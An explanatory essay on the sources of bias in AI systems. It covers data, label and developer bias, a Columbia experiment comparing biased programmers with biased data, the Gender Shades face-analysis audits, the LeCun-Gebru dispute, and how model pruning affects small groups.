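# Where bias in AI systems comes from, and whether bad training data is the main cause

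## Data, labels and developers: three sources of bias

Bias in an AI system is a systematic error or disadvantage in its outputs that falls on one group of people more than on another. A hiring program is biased if it scores women below equally able men, and a medical program is biased if it misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Unlike random error, bias does not shrink when more data of the same kind is added, as Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) point out in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*.

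Many people trace bias in AI systems to bad training data, the past records from which a system learns. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call this a common refrain and mention the heated argument that followed when Yann LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher, posted a comment to that effect. They object that this view treats data as fixed and separate from the people and institutions that produced it, and they add that some problems arise elsewhere, but they do not say the view is false. Judging whether bad data are the main cause requires knowing the other possible causes, and the easiest way to find them is to follow the steps a developer takes to build a system.

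### From past records to a decision

Most systems that score people come from supervised learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past cases with known answers. Suppose an engineering firm wants a program to sort job applications. It collects the files of 1,000 people who have worked for it to use as examples. From each file it takes the person's degree, years of experience and earlier employers as features, the facts that the model may use. It also needs a label, the recorded answer the model learns to predict. The firm wants to know who will do the job well, but no file contains that, so it uses the rating that each person's supervisor gave after a year.

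Next, software trains the model by adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions are as close as possible, on average, to the labels. The firm uses only some of its files for training and keeps the rest for choosing and testing the model. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, a developer with 1,000 examples trains on 600, uses 100 to choose between candidate models and keeps 300 for a final test. The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and someone at the firm must choose a cut-off, say 0.7, above which an applicant gets an interview. Once the system is in use, a recruiter follows the scores or overrides them.

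Data bias is a fault in the training data's coverage of people or cases, or in what the data record about them. Suppose only 80 of the 1,000 files belong to women, and women more often reached the firm by an unusual route, such as a mathematics degree. The model has few cases from which to learn that this route works, so its scores for women will be less reliable than those for men.

Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded label and what it stands for, where the gap differs between groups. Suppose the supervisors give a good rating to 80 of every 100 men who do the job well, but to only 60 of every 100 women who do. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly will pass over good women twice as often as good men. The final test will not reveal this, because the 300 test files carry ratings from the same supervisors. The rating is a proxy label, a measurable substitute for something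 that nobody can observe directly. Many criminal-justice systems use arrests as a proxy for crime in the same way.

Developer bias comes from developers' prejudices or from the target, features, model, cut-off or instructions they choose. Suppose a developer decides that a gap of more than six months in someone's work history should count against them. That rule disadvantages mothers more than fathers, whether or not the developer considered this effect.

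A fix that works for one source of bias can do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and it underrates women. He also adds many more women, but nothing changes. The heart-attack model lacked examples, while the hiring model had learned from skewed ratings, and the records he added had skewed ratings too.

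They also express this in symbols. X and Y are what one would like to know about people (say, true skill and true performance), and X′ and Y′ are what the files contain. A sampling function s determines which people enter the files, r turns X into X′, and t turns Y into Y′. The model is a function f from X′ to Y′, and h turns its prediction into a decision. Having too few women in the files is a fault in s, and skewed ratings are a fault in t. Collecting more files changes s but not t, which is why the colleague's attempt failed.

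### Where the sources run together

However, the developer at the engineering firm chose t, and could have used sales, completed projects, or a blind review of each person's work instead. Using the supervisors' ratings was a design decision, but anyone who examines the files later will see a fault in the data. Label bias deserves its own name largely because it can be blamed on either the data or the developers.

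*Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) describes a Spanish research project on diseases of ageing whose hearing-loss dataset sorted participants by a standard list of occupations that had no entry for homemakers. When the project added one, 35% of the women turned out to belong in it, and none of the men. The original records had misdescribed those women, so this is data bias. But it came from the design of the list and the decision to use it, not from a failure to include these women or from wrongly recorded answers.

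Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* that all data reflect somebody's choices and power, so there is no neutral dataset from which a biased one departs. In 2015, Facebook's software for enforcing its real-name rule rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans and cancelled their accounts. One could blame training data with too few such names. Miceli and colleagues accept that explanation but think it is incomplete, because it leaves out who decided what a real name looks like and whether Facebook needed the rule at all. If they are right, bad data are never the ultimate cause of bias. The data may still be the best place to intervene, and one can find that out without first settling whether neutral data exist.

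These sources can also make each other worse. Developers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, and Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that this can hurt performance most on cases that are rare in the training data, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about common cases. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, also links design to data by defining algorithmic bias as uneven error rates that result from design choices, especially for groups underrepresented in the data.

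### Accurate records of an unequal world

Even accurate data can lead to unwelcome results. Historical bias occurs when data accurately record an unequal world, and a model that learns them well reproduces the inequality.

Two examples from Suresh and Guttag show how this differs from unrepresentative data. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million photographs meant to cover natural images in general. About 45% of them come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it does worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in a photograph from Pakistan or India. Because the collection does not match the world, the obvious remedy is to add more photographs from those countries. The second example, image searches for "CEO", comes from an earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). Women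 ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so a search that showed women 5% of the time would match the world, and collecting more photographs in the same way would not change the figure. Google changed its results to show more women, which meant deciding that they should not match the actual proportion.

(A sample can match the world and still be thin. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults under 40, a faithful sample gives a model few pregnant patients to learn from.)

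Amazon's hiring tool is a standard example of historical bias. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the company built a program between 2014 and 2017 that rated applicants for technical jobs from one to five. It trained the program on ten years of its own hiring records, in which men got the jobs. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or the names of two all-women's colleges. Removing those terms did not fix the problem, because the program found other signs of an applicant's sex, and Amazon abandoned the project. Darapaneni and colleagues write that "the data was accurate", but Amazon did not want to reproduce the hiring pattern it recorded.

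That is true if the label is read as a record of whom Amazon hired, which the data captured accurately. But the data may have been badly wrong as a measure of who would have done the job well, because Amazon never saw how the applicants it turned down would have performed. Whether the same column shows historical bias or label bias therefore depends on what the company meant to predict.

Some researchers would not call historical bias a bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski reserve the word for systematic error, and hold that a real, properly measured difference between groups is just a characteristic of those groups, however unfair. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, instead measure bias against what a fair system would require, and by that standard a model that faithfully learns old discrimination has gone wrong. Historical bias therefore counts as bias if the definition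 includes disadvantage as well as error. But in a pure case of historical bias the records are accurate, so it is evidence that bias can come from data without the data being bad.

### How researchers draw the lines

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine published schemes for classifying bias in AI and found that they broadly agree on the stages at which bias enters. All nine include data, modelling and deployment; five add a design stage before data, and two add monitoring at the end. The schemes differ in how they name individual biases and where they draw the boundaries between them, and the categories overlap and vary in breadth.

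In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential early scheme that classifies bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from individuals, including designers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from the attempt to turn human affairs into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the times differ from those the designers had in mind. The scheme has no separate category for training data, and far less software learned from data when it was published.

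Suresh and Guttag go by the stage of the work and arrive at seven sources. Historical, representation and measurement bias belong to the making of the data, and measurement bias includes the choice of a poor label. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things, and learning bias when choices in training widen the differences in performance. Evaluation bias comes from unsuitable tests, and deployment bias from using a system for something other than its purpose. Maghool and Ceravolo return to origins and name three: societal prejudices, human subjectivity and technical limitations. The schemes would sort the engineering firm's possible faults roughly like this:

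| Fault | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Suresh and Guttag | Maghool and Ceravolo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few women in the files | No separate category | Representation | Human subjectivity or technical limitations |
| Supervisors underrate women | Preexisting | Measurement | Human subjectivity, societal prejudices |
| Accurate record of unequal careers | Preexisting | Historical | Societal prejudices |
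| Training method that favours the majority | Technical | Learning | Technical limitations |
| Recruiters use the score for a different job | Emergent | Deployment | Human subjectivity or technical limitations |

Only Suresh and Guttag's scheme comes close to separating data from developers, and even that scheme classes the developer's choice of label under data. Maghool and Ceravolo group developers with the people who label data, under human subjectivity, and group imbalanced datasets with the constraints of algorithms. They separately list flaws in modelling, including biased data, missing data, wrong labels and imbalance, but the list leaves open who or what caused them.

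Standards bodies separate these sources more sharply. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) has separate headings for human cognitive biases, data bias and engineering decisions, and it places labels and labelling under data. DIN's draft European standard, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (November 2026), also distinguishes data bias from bias caused by the algorithm's design. Anyone who counts causes under the ISO headings will attribute every badly chosen label to data, and so will blame data more often than someone who attributes the choice to the developer who made it.

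### What "main driver" could mean

People who agree on the categories can still mean different things by the main driver of bias. They may mean the source that would reduce bias the most if fixed. Finding that source requires changing one factor at a time and comparing the results, as in an experiment with about 400 engineers that compared the effects of biased programmers and biased data.

Or they may mean the source that varies most between systems. Suppose every engineering firm in a country trains on the same skewed ratings but picks its own cut-off. The cut-offs would then explain all the variation in the gap from firm to firm, though the ratings might still produce most of the gap at each one. A buyer comparing products would worry about the cut-offs, while a regulator who wanted smaller gaps everywhere would start with the ratings.

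Others mean the point where bias first enters. That is nearly always society, since the supervisors' prejudices are older than the software. But if we count only from the start of the project, the first source can be the developer's choice of what to predict, which can come before any data.

The repair meaning is the useful one for anyone who wants to reduce bias, but it can lead to a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose the firm's model invites good male applicants to interview more often than good female ones, with a gap of 10 percentage points. Repairing the data reduces the gap to 2 points. Better choices by the developer, with the original data, reduce it to 4, and both repairs together reduce it to 1.

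Repairing the data alone closes 8 points of the 10-point gap, and repairing the developer's choices alone closes 6, but doing both closes only 9. The two repairs therefore overlap by 5 points (8 + 6 − 9 = 5), which either one would remove. Attributing 80% of the gap to data and 60% to developers counts those 5 points twice and gives a total of 140%. Such an overlap would be expected if the files held few women and the training method gave little weight to small groups. Adding more women to the files would help, and so would a method that gave them more weight, but whichever change came second would add much less. Suresh and Guttag similarly observe that a more balanced sample can help prevent learning bias.

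Each source's share depends on which repair the firm makes first. If it starts with the data, they account for 8 of the 9 points, or 89%, and the developer's choices account for 1. If it starts with the developer's choices, those account for 6 points and the data for 3, or 33%. Averaging the two orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value, assigns 5.5 of the 9 points to the data and 3.5 to the developer's choices. But this method splits the 5 shared points equally by convention, not because of anything in the model.

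The ranking is the same in either order. Data repair gains more than developer repair when each comes first (8 against 6) and when each comes second (3 against 1), so data are the main driver in the repair sense in this example, even though no single percentage describes their share. In other cases, the joint gain can exceed the sum of the separate gains. If the gap fell from 10 to 9 after either repair alone but to 2 after both, the separate gains would add up to 2 and the joint gain would be 8. Someone who tried the repairs one at a time would then conclude that neither source mattered much.

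No one can yet work out such figures in advance. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of how models change during training, describes attempts to make models fairer as trial and error, because no theory predicts how a given change to the training data will affect the finished model. To learn that repaired data would bring the gap down to 2, the firm has to repair the data, retrain the model and measure the gap again.

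## An experiment with 400 engineers: biased programmers or biased data?

Researchers at Columbia University tested the claim by having about 400 engineers build the same model, randomly varying the data, advice and incentives each received (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020, *Biased Programmers?*). They concluded that biased predictions come mostly from biased training data.

The researchers wanted to compare two common explanations of bias. One is biased data, and the other is programmers who differ from the public and pass their own biases into their code. The AI Now Institute's *Why Tech Billionaires Are Spending to Restrain Artificial Intelligence*, for example, blames biased algorithms on a mostly white and male workforce of coders. A company will spend its money on better data if it accepts the first explanation, and on hiring and training if it accepts the second.

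### The engineers and their task

About 80% of the engineers came from a machine-learning bootcamp, where the researchers ran the experiment once in spring and once in autumn. More than half of these participants had already graduated, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company, though on average they had only 1.2 years of work experience. For them the task was a graded homework assignment. The rest were 60 freelancers from an online platform, with an average of 3.9 years of experience. (Cowgill and colleagues put the freelancers at 20% of the total, but 60 is only 15% of 400.)

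Every engineer had to write a program that predicts people's maths test scores from the kind of facts that appear on a job application. The data came from the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which a representative sample of the population takes a standard test. Each engineer trained a model on some of this data and then used it to predict the scores of 20,000 other people. Together, the engineers produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew the real scores of all 20,000 people, an advantage employers rarely have.

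The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. One group received a representative sample of training data, and the other three received a skewed sample. Of those three, the control group received no advice, another received a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the last received the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for skewed samples.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the public registration of the trial, calls the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. It does not give the rule for choosing those people, but invented numbers can show how such a sample misleads a model. Suppose a town has 100 men and 100 women, and in each group half score 300 and half score 240, so both groups average 270. A convenience sample includes 40 of the 50 high-scoring men and 10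 of the 50 low-scoring men, but 10 of the 50 high-scoring women and 40 of the 50 low-scoring women. The sample has 50 people of each sex, so counting men and women would not reveal the problem. But the men in it average 288 and the women 252, and a model trained on it will learn a 36-point gap that does not exist in the town.

An engineer who knows how likely strong and weak women were to enter the sample can correct this without collecting more data. A strong woman had a one-in-five chance, so each strong woman in the sample should count five times. A weak woman had a four-in-five chance, so each should count 1.25 times. With those weights, the women's average returns to 270. The short paper covered correction methods of this general kind. But someone who has only the sample does not know those chances and must estimate them from other evidence.

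The engineers had good reason to try, because their rewards depended on accuracy. According to the registration, freelancers would compete for prizes and bonuses, and students' grades would depend on how well their models predicted the scores of a representative population. Within each group, the researchers also planned to randomly assign each student a higher or lower pass mark, and to offer more or less extra credit for the same improvement, to test whether stronger incentives reduce bias.

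The researchers measured bias by comparing each model's predictions with people's real scores, and by giving the models pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. Traditional studies of hiring discrimination similarly send out matching résumés under men's and women's names, but a name can also suggest class or ethnicity. In this experiment, the researchers could change the recorded gender and nothing else.

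Neither measure is enough alone. If an engineer deletes gender from the features, swapping a candidate's gender will not change the predictions, even if the model still underrates women because of their occupations. A comparison with real scores would reveal that error. The swap also cannot show whether a predicted difference between two otherwise identical candidates is false or accurate, since men and women with those characteristics may really differ on average in the test.

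### Better data and harder work

Engineers who trained on the representative sample built less biased models. In their four-page summary of the results, Cowgill and colleagues do not give the size of this effect in test points, but they report that a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' own effort. Engineers with the representative sample spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good, so engineers have more reason to put it in.

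If better data reduced a 36-point gap by 30 points, about 20 of those points would come directly from the data and 10 from the engineers' extra work. In the repair sense of "main driver", all 30 points are attributed to the data, since nobody told these engineers to work harder. But a company whose engineers cannot add hours because of a fixed deadline should expect a reduction closer to 20 points. A company that pays its engineers more to perfect a model built on skewed data will get less for its money than one that also improves the data.

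This division into thirds is less certain than the main finding. The researchers assigned the data at random but not the hours of work, and no group with better data worked exactly as long as the control group. They therefore had to estimate how much of the improvement came from the hours worked. The random incentives help with this estimate because they led some engineers to work harder for reasons unrelated to the data.

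In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on MIT seminars that included a talk by Cowgill, Klein (2020) writes that both biased data and biased programmers affected the outcome, because data, effort and incentives reinforce each other. This uses "biased programmers" loosely. An engineer who stops work early because the data are poor may produce a more biased model, but stopping early is not evidence of prejudice.

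The plain reminder helped too, though not mainly in the way one might hope. It made the models more accurate, mostly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. In statistics, bias is the amount by which predictions miss in a consistent direction, and variance measures how widely they scatter. Leaving aside chance variation in the scores themselves, the two add up as follows:

average squared error = bias² + variance

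Suppose a woman's real score is 270, and two engineers' models predict 230 and 270 for her. The average prediction is 250, so the bias is −20 and its square is 400. Each prediction is 20 points from that average, so the variance is also 400 and the total error is 800. Suppose a reminder then leads both engineers to check their work, and their models predict 245 and 255. The variance drops to 25 and the total error to 425, almost half what it was. But the models still underrate her by 20 points on average. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would think the reminder had largely solved the problem.

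Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of the engineers given it did not follow its advice, and the group's models turned out worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in the registration that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly.

The engineers who understood the paper succeeded, which shows that a developer can partly correct for a bad sample. Their results do not show how much following the advice would help the average engineer, because those who understood it may simply have been better engineers. To find out, one could give every engineer in one group software that applies the correction automatically, and compare their results with those of engineers without it.

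### Whether it matters who writes the code

If programmers' prejudices were an important source of bias, some programmers should write more biased code than others. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise used here to measure how readily people link men or women with careers. Engineers whose results indicated little implicit bias did not write less biased code either.

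This counts against the idea that a company can fix its models by hiring different individuals, but the makeup of the sample limits how much it can rule out. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or about 116 people, which is probably enough to reveal a large difference between men and women but perhaps not a small one. Only about 5%, or 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to conclude much about them. The association test also covered only gender and careers, not prejudice in general. The engineers' task concerned maths, and someone could hold a gender stereotype about careers but not about maths, or the reverse.

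The technology news site VentureBeat at first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias. It later corrected its headline and text, and explained that individual engineers were about equally biased regardless of race or gender.

Men's and women's models were equally good at predicting scores, but their errors were uncorrelated, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's helped more than averaging two men's. Two men's models were more likely to be wrong about the same people, and averaging their predictions did little to cancel those mistakes.

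The size of this advantage depends on the correlation between the errors. If two models have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging removes only a fifth of the variance. With no correlation, it removes half. (The 0.6 is an illustration and does not come from the experiment.)

VentureBeat concluded that more diverse teams are less likely to compound their biases. This is true of mistakes that differ from one engineer to another, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. If a skewed sample leads every engineer's model to underrate women by 20 points, the average will also underrate them by 20 points, however diverse the team is. Cowgill and colleagues report that combining models across groups improves predictive performance, but this does not mean that it corrects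 for bad data.

Other researchers have looked at programmers' attitudes instead of their demographics. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, complain of a "deafening silence" about programmers' role in reducing bias. They study how programmers' sense of social responsibility, and their attitudes to some groups' dominance over others, affect their intention to correct bias. But intending to correct bias may not produce a fairer model. The Columbia engineers who reduced bias with the technical paper were those who understood it, and a well-meaning programmer could still get the weights wrong.

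### What the design left out

The experiment gives good reason to think that a badly skewed sample does more harm than engineers' own prejudices or carelessness when they have a sound label and a fixed target. It is hard to conclude more than that, because the experiment did not treat the two sides of the comparison equally.

The researchers fully corrected the sampling by replacing a skewed sample with a representative one. They gave developers only a reminder and a short paper that most recipients did not follow. They could not randomly make some engineers prejudiced and others fair-minded, so they compared engineers who already differed in gender, ethnicity and test results. Correcting the data worked better than these limited measures for developers. This result helps a manager choose between those particular measures, but it does not show what fully correcting developers' biases would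 have achieved.

The researchers also chose how skewed the data would be. They describe the skew as realistic, but real samples vary, and the answer could vary with them. Suppose that in the town example, the convenience sample picks up 30 of the 50 strong men and 20 of the weak ones, with the reverse for women. The false gap is then 12 points instead of 36. If careless modelling added another 15 points, it would be a larger source of bias than the data here, but a smaller one in the original example. The experiment can therefore show that data mattered more than developers at the skew the researchers chose, but not how their effects compare in general.

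The rewards probably also limited developer bias. An engineer who underrated women out of prejudice would have lost marks or money, because the researchers scored every model against the real results of a representative population. Most companies cannot check their models this way. An engineering firm that tests its hiring model on its own past employees might reward an engineer for reproducing the firm's prejudices.

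Even more importantly, the engineers did not make some of the decisions that can introduce bias. The researchers varied how people came to be included in the data (s in Suresh and Guttag's notation) but kept constant how the label recorded what one wants to know (t). The label was a score on a standard test. If it had been a supervisor's opinion of each person's maths ability, a representative sample would not have removed the supervisors' prejudices. The researchers also chose what to predict, and the engineers produced scores without choosing a cut-off or deciding who would get a job.

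Including skewed ratings would probably have increased the total bias. This increase would strengthen or weaken the claim, depending on whether one blames a poor label on the data or on the developer who chose it.

In other work on labels that come from human decisions, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) uses a formal model to show that an algorithm trained on past decisions can remove the bias in them only if the people who made the decisions were inconsistent enough. Suppose recruiters always reject graduates of a certain college. The company's records will then contain no evidence of how those graduates would have performed, and the algorithm may copy the rejections or even make them more extreme. If the recruiters are erratic, some of these graduates will be hired, and the algorithm can learn from their success. The Columbia engineers did not face this problem,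 because everyone in the survey took the test, whether or not any employer would have hired them.

The comparison also left out historical bias. If unequal schooling has lowered one group's maths scores, even the representative sample contained that difference, and a comparison with real scores would not count it as bias.

### How firm the evidence is

Cowgill and colleagues describe the trial as preregistered, which means researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. The registration dates from 20 May 2019, 17 days after the stated start of the trial. It lists only one kind of outcome, the accuracy of the models' predictions, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua said they would use to compare bias. They planned from the beginning to compare representative with skewed data, male with other programmers, and stronger with weaker incentives. But they did not list hours of work as an outcome,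 so the finding about effort deserves less confidence than the one about data.

The sample also differed from the registered plan, which called for 464 programmers, including 200 freelancers. The researchers ended up with 60 freelancers, so the results depend more than planned on people with little professional experience. Experienced developers might notice a skewed data sample sooner, which would make the data matter less. They might also have settled habits and ignore a technical paper even more often.

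Cowgill and colleagues reported their full results in a 44-page manuscript in June 2020. *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Dell'Acqua's 2022 doctoral dissertation, has a chapter on the sources of AI bias and what managers can do about them. Cowgill's CV from May 2026 lists the experiment among selected publications only as a 2020 conference paper.

The experiment also predates AI coding agents, which can now write much of a model's code. An agent might not reproduce the result about effort, since it has no grade to earn and its user can decide how long it works. But an agent may still be prejudiced. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes a test in which three language models assigned imaginary students to software teams. All three were more likely to put men in core development, and men were at least 80% less likely than women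 to be assigned to interface design. The gap was largest for GPT 5.2.

Assigning people to teams is a different task from building a model that predicts their maths scores, and a bias in the first may not affect the second. Among the Columbia engineers, results on the implicit-bias test did not predict how biased their code was. One could test this by giving agents the Columbia task, with both the skewed and the representative samples, and checking their models against the same 20,000 real scores.

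## Face analysis: unrepresentative photographs and the choice of model

The Columbia researchers skewed their sample on purpose. The best-known evidence that unrepresentative data cause bias in commercial products comes from face-analysis software.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. They first examined two existing collections of test photographs. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a program could misclassify all of them and still look accurate.

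They therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the number of women in their parliaments and for the contrast in skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. The programs misclassified these percentages of each group:

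| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The same pattern appeared when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good and consistent quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. They checked this because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained some of the pattern. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, and it got 23.8% of them wrong.

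The companies did not say what data they had trained on, so the audit measured the bias but did not directly show its cause. Unrepresentative training photographs are a likely explanation, given how lopsided the public collections were. But skin colour alone cannot fully explain the bias, because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rarer in the training data.

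The companies' cut-offs may also have contributed. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and only 0.7% of men, as one would expect from a program that labels a face male unless the evidence for female is strong. A different cut-off would have moved some of the errors from women to men, but the companies gave users no way to change it. However, if each program used one cut-off for everyone, the cut-off cannot explain why Face++ did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women, and that difference must come from the scores.

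Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The improvement shows that the bias was fixable. But Microsoft said it had both broadened its training photographs and improved its classifier, so the re-audit cannot separate the effect of better data from that of a better model.

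### Why a small group gets larger errors

A program can do worse on a small group even if nobody involved is prejudiced, because training aims for a low average error. In the notation of Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, training looks for the settings θ that minimise

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, yᵢ is that example's label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Every face counts once, so a group with 5% of the faces has 5% of the weight in the average.

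Suppose a program estimates people's ages from photographs and has only one number left to set, a correction of θ years that it adds to every estimate. For 95 of every 100 training faces, the right correction is 0. For the other five, it is 10. If the penalty is the square of the error, training minimises

0.95θ² + 0.05(θ − 10)²

The minimum is at θ = 0.5, where the program's estimates are off by half a year for the majority and 9.5 years for the minority. A slightly larger correction would help each minority face 19 times as much as it would hurt each majority face, but there are 19 times as many majority faces, so the average would not improve.

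With equal numbers of both groups, training would produce a correction of 5, and everyone's estimate would be five years off. Balancing the data would divide the error equally but make the majority's estimates much worse. A more flexible model could use other features of the photograph to apply a correction of 0 to some faces and 10 to others. It could do this even with the original 95 to 5 split, as long as the minority's photographs gave it enough to learn from. So the minority's error depends on both the mix of photographs and the model.

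Real face-analysis networks have millions of adjustable numbers and are closer to the flexible model. But their capacity is still limited, and they have fewer examples from which to learn what is distinctive about a small group.

### The dispute between LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020, Twitter users tried PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a heavily pixelated portrait into a sharp one. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. PULSE cannot recover the original face, so it searches the faces that a pretrained network can generate until it finds one that would look the same if pixelated.

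Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the network had learned from portraits of mainly white people, and predicted that the same system, trained on photographs from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and was at the time helping to lead Google's research on AI ethics, replied that she was tired of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She thought researchers like LeCun were ignoring scholars who had long studied how such harms arise, including how they depend on who builds a system and whom it is used on.

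LeCun answered that he was talking about this particular system and had never said data were the only source of bias. He listed others, including the features, the model's architecture, the objective it is trained on and the way people deploy it. He also argued that bias does more damage in a deployed product than in an academic paper, so engineers should worry about it more than researchers. The argument grew bitter, and LeCun left Twitter for a while. *The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* (2021), a blog post hostile to Gebru, blames his departure on a pile-on.

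LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why a program drew a white face, while Gebru was objecting to that kind of answer as an account of the harm AI does. One can accept LeCun's prediction about Senegal and still agree with Gebru.

His prediction is probably right. In the age example, reversing the shares of the two groups would change the correction from 0.5 to 9.5, and the former majority would get the bad estimates. But this shows only that the data affect the bias, and the model may affect it too. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with networks of this kind, got more varied faces from a pixelated portrait by starting the search from different random points. Measuring how much the model contributes requires holding the photographs fixed and varying the rest.

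### The same photographs, different models

Sara Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) argues that researchers have neglected how the choice of model contributes to bias. A model can amplify the bias in its data, and some designs do so more than others, yet many researchers believe that a model merely reflects that bias. Hooker also makes a practical argument for changing the design, which may take less work than rebalancing the dataset. To rebalance a dataset, developers must know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble, and must have reliable labels for those characteristics and for everything that stands in for them. They rarely have that knowledge or those labels.

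Collecting better photographs is hard. Alice Xiang's essay *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes how IBM published Diversity in Faces, a varied set of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, to help researchers check their models for bias. People sued IBM under an Illinois privacy law for processing their faces without consent, and sued Microsoft and Google for using the collection. IBM withdrew it.

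Hooker's evidence that design matters comes largely from compression and differential privacy, two techniques that developers use for reasons unrelated to fairness. (She also mentions the length of training, since a developer who stops early may stop before the model has learned the rare cases.)

Pruning makes a model small enough to run on a phone or camera by deleting the weights, the numbers in the network, that matter least. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs, and blond women 14%. Deleting 95% of the network's weights reduced its overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the false-positive rate, the share of people without blond hair who were classified as blond, rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women.

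Those percentages are relative to different starting points, so they make the effect on men look larger than it is. The men's false-positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and the women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. The pruned network also missed real blond hair more often, and this rate rose by more percentage points for women than for men. The results by age are better evidence that pruning can widen a gap. The false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 2.7% among younger people and from 3.2% to 4.3% among older people, and the network also missed older people's blond hair more often.

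Tran and colleagues explain why pruning can have this effect. Developers usually delete the numbers closest to zero. In the age program, this would change the correction from 0.5 to 0. The majority's estimates would become perfect, and the minority's would be ten years off instead of 9.5. Something similar happened when they pruned a network that classified faces by ethnicity. The network stayed accurate on white faces, which made up 42% of the data, and even improved on them after heavy pruning, but its accuracy fell sharply on the smallest category, which made up 7%.

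They prove an upper limit on how much a group can lose. If pruning moves the model's settings by a distance D, the group's average penalty rises by at most about

gD + ½λD²

where g is the size of the group's gradient, a measure of how steeply its penalty changes as the settings change, and λ measures how sharply the penalty curves. In the age program, the minority's gradient is 19, the distance is 0.5 and λ is 2. The limit is therefore 9.5 + 0.25 = 9.75, exactly the amount by which the minority's squared error rises, from 90.25 to 100. The majority's gradient is only 1. Smaller groups tend to end training with larger gradients, so the same change to the model can hurt them more. Tran and colleagues largely removed the disparity by adding a penalty for it to the training objective, without any new photographs.

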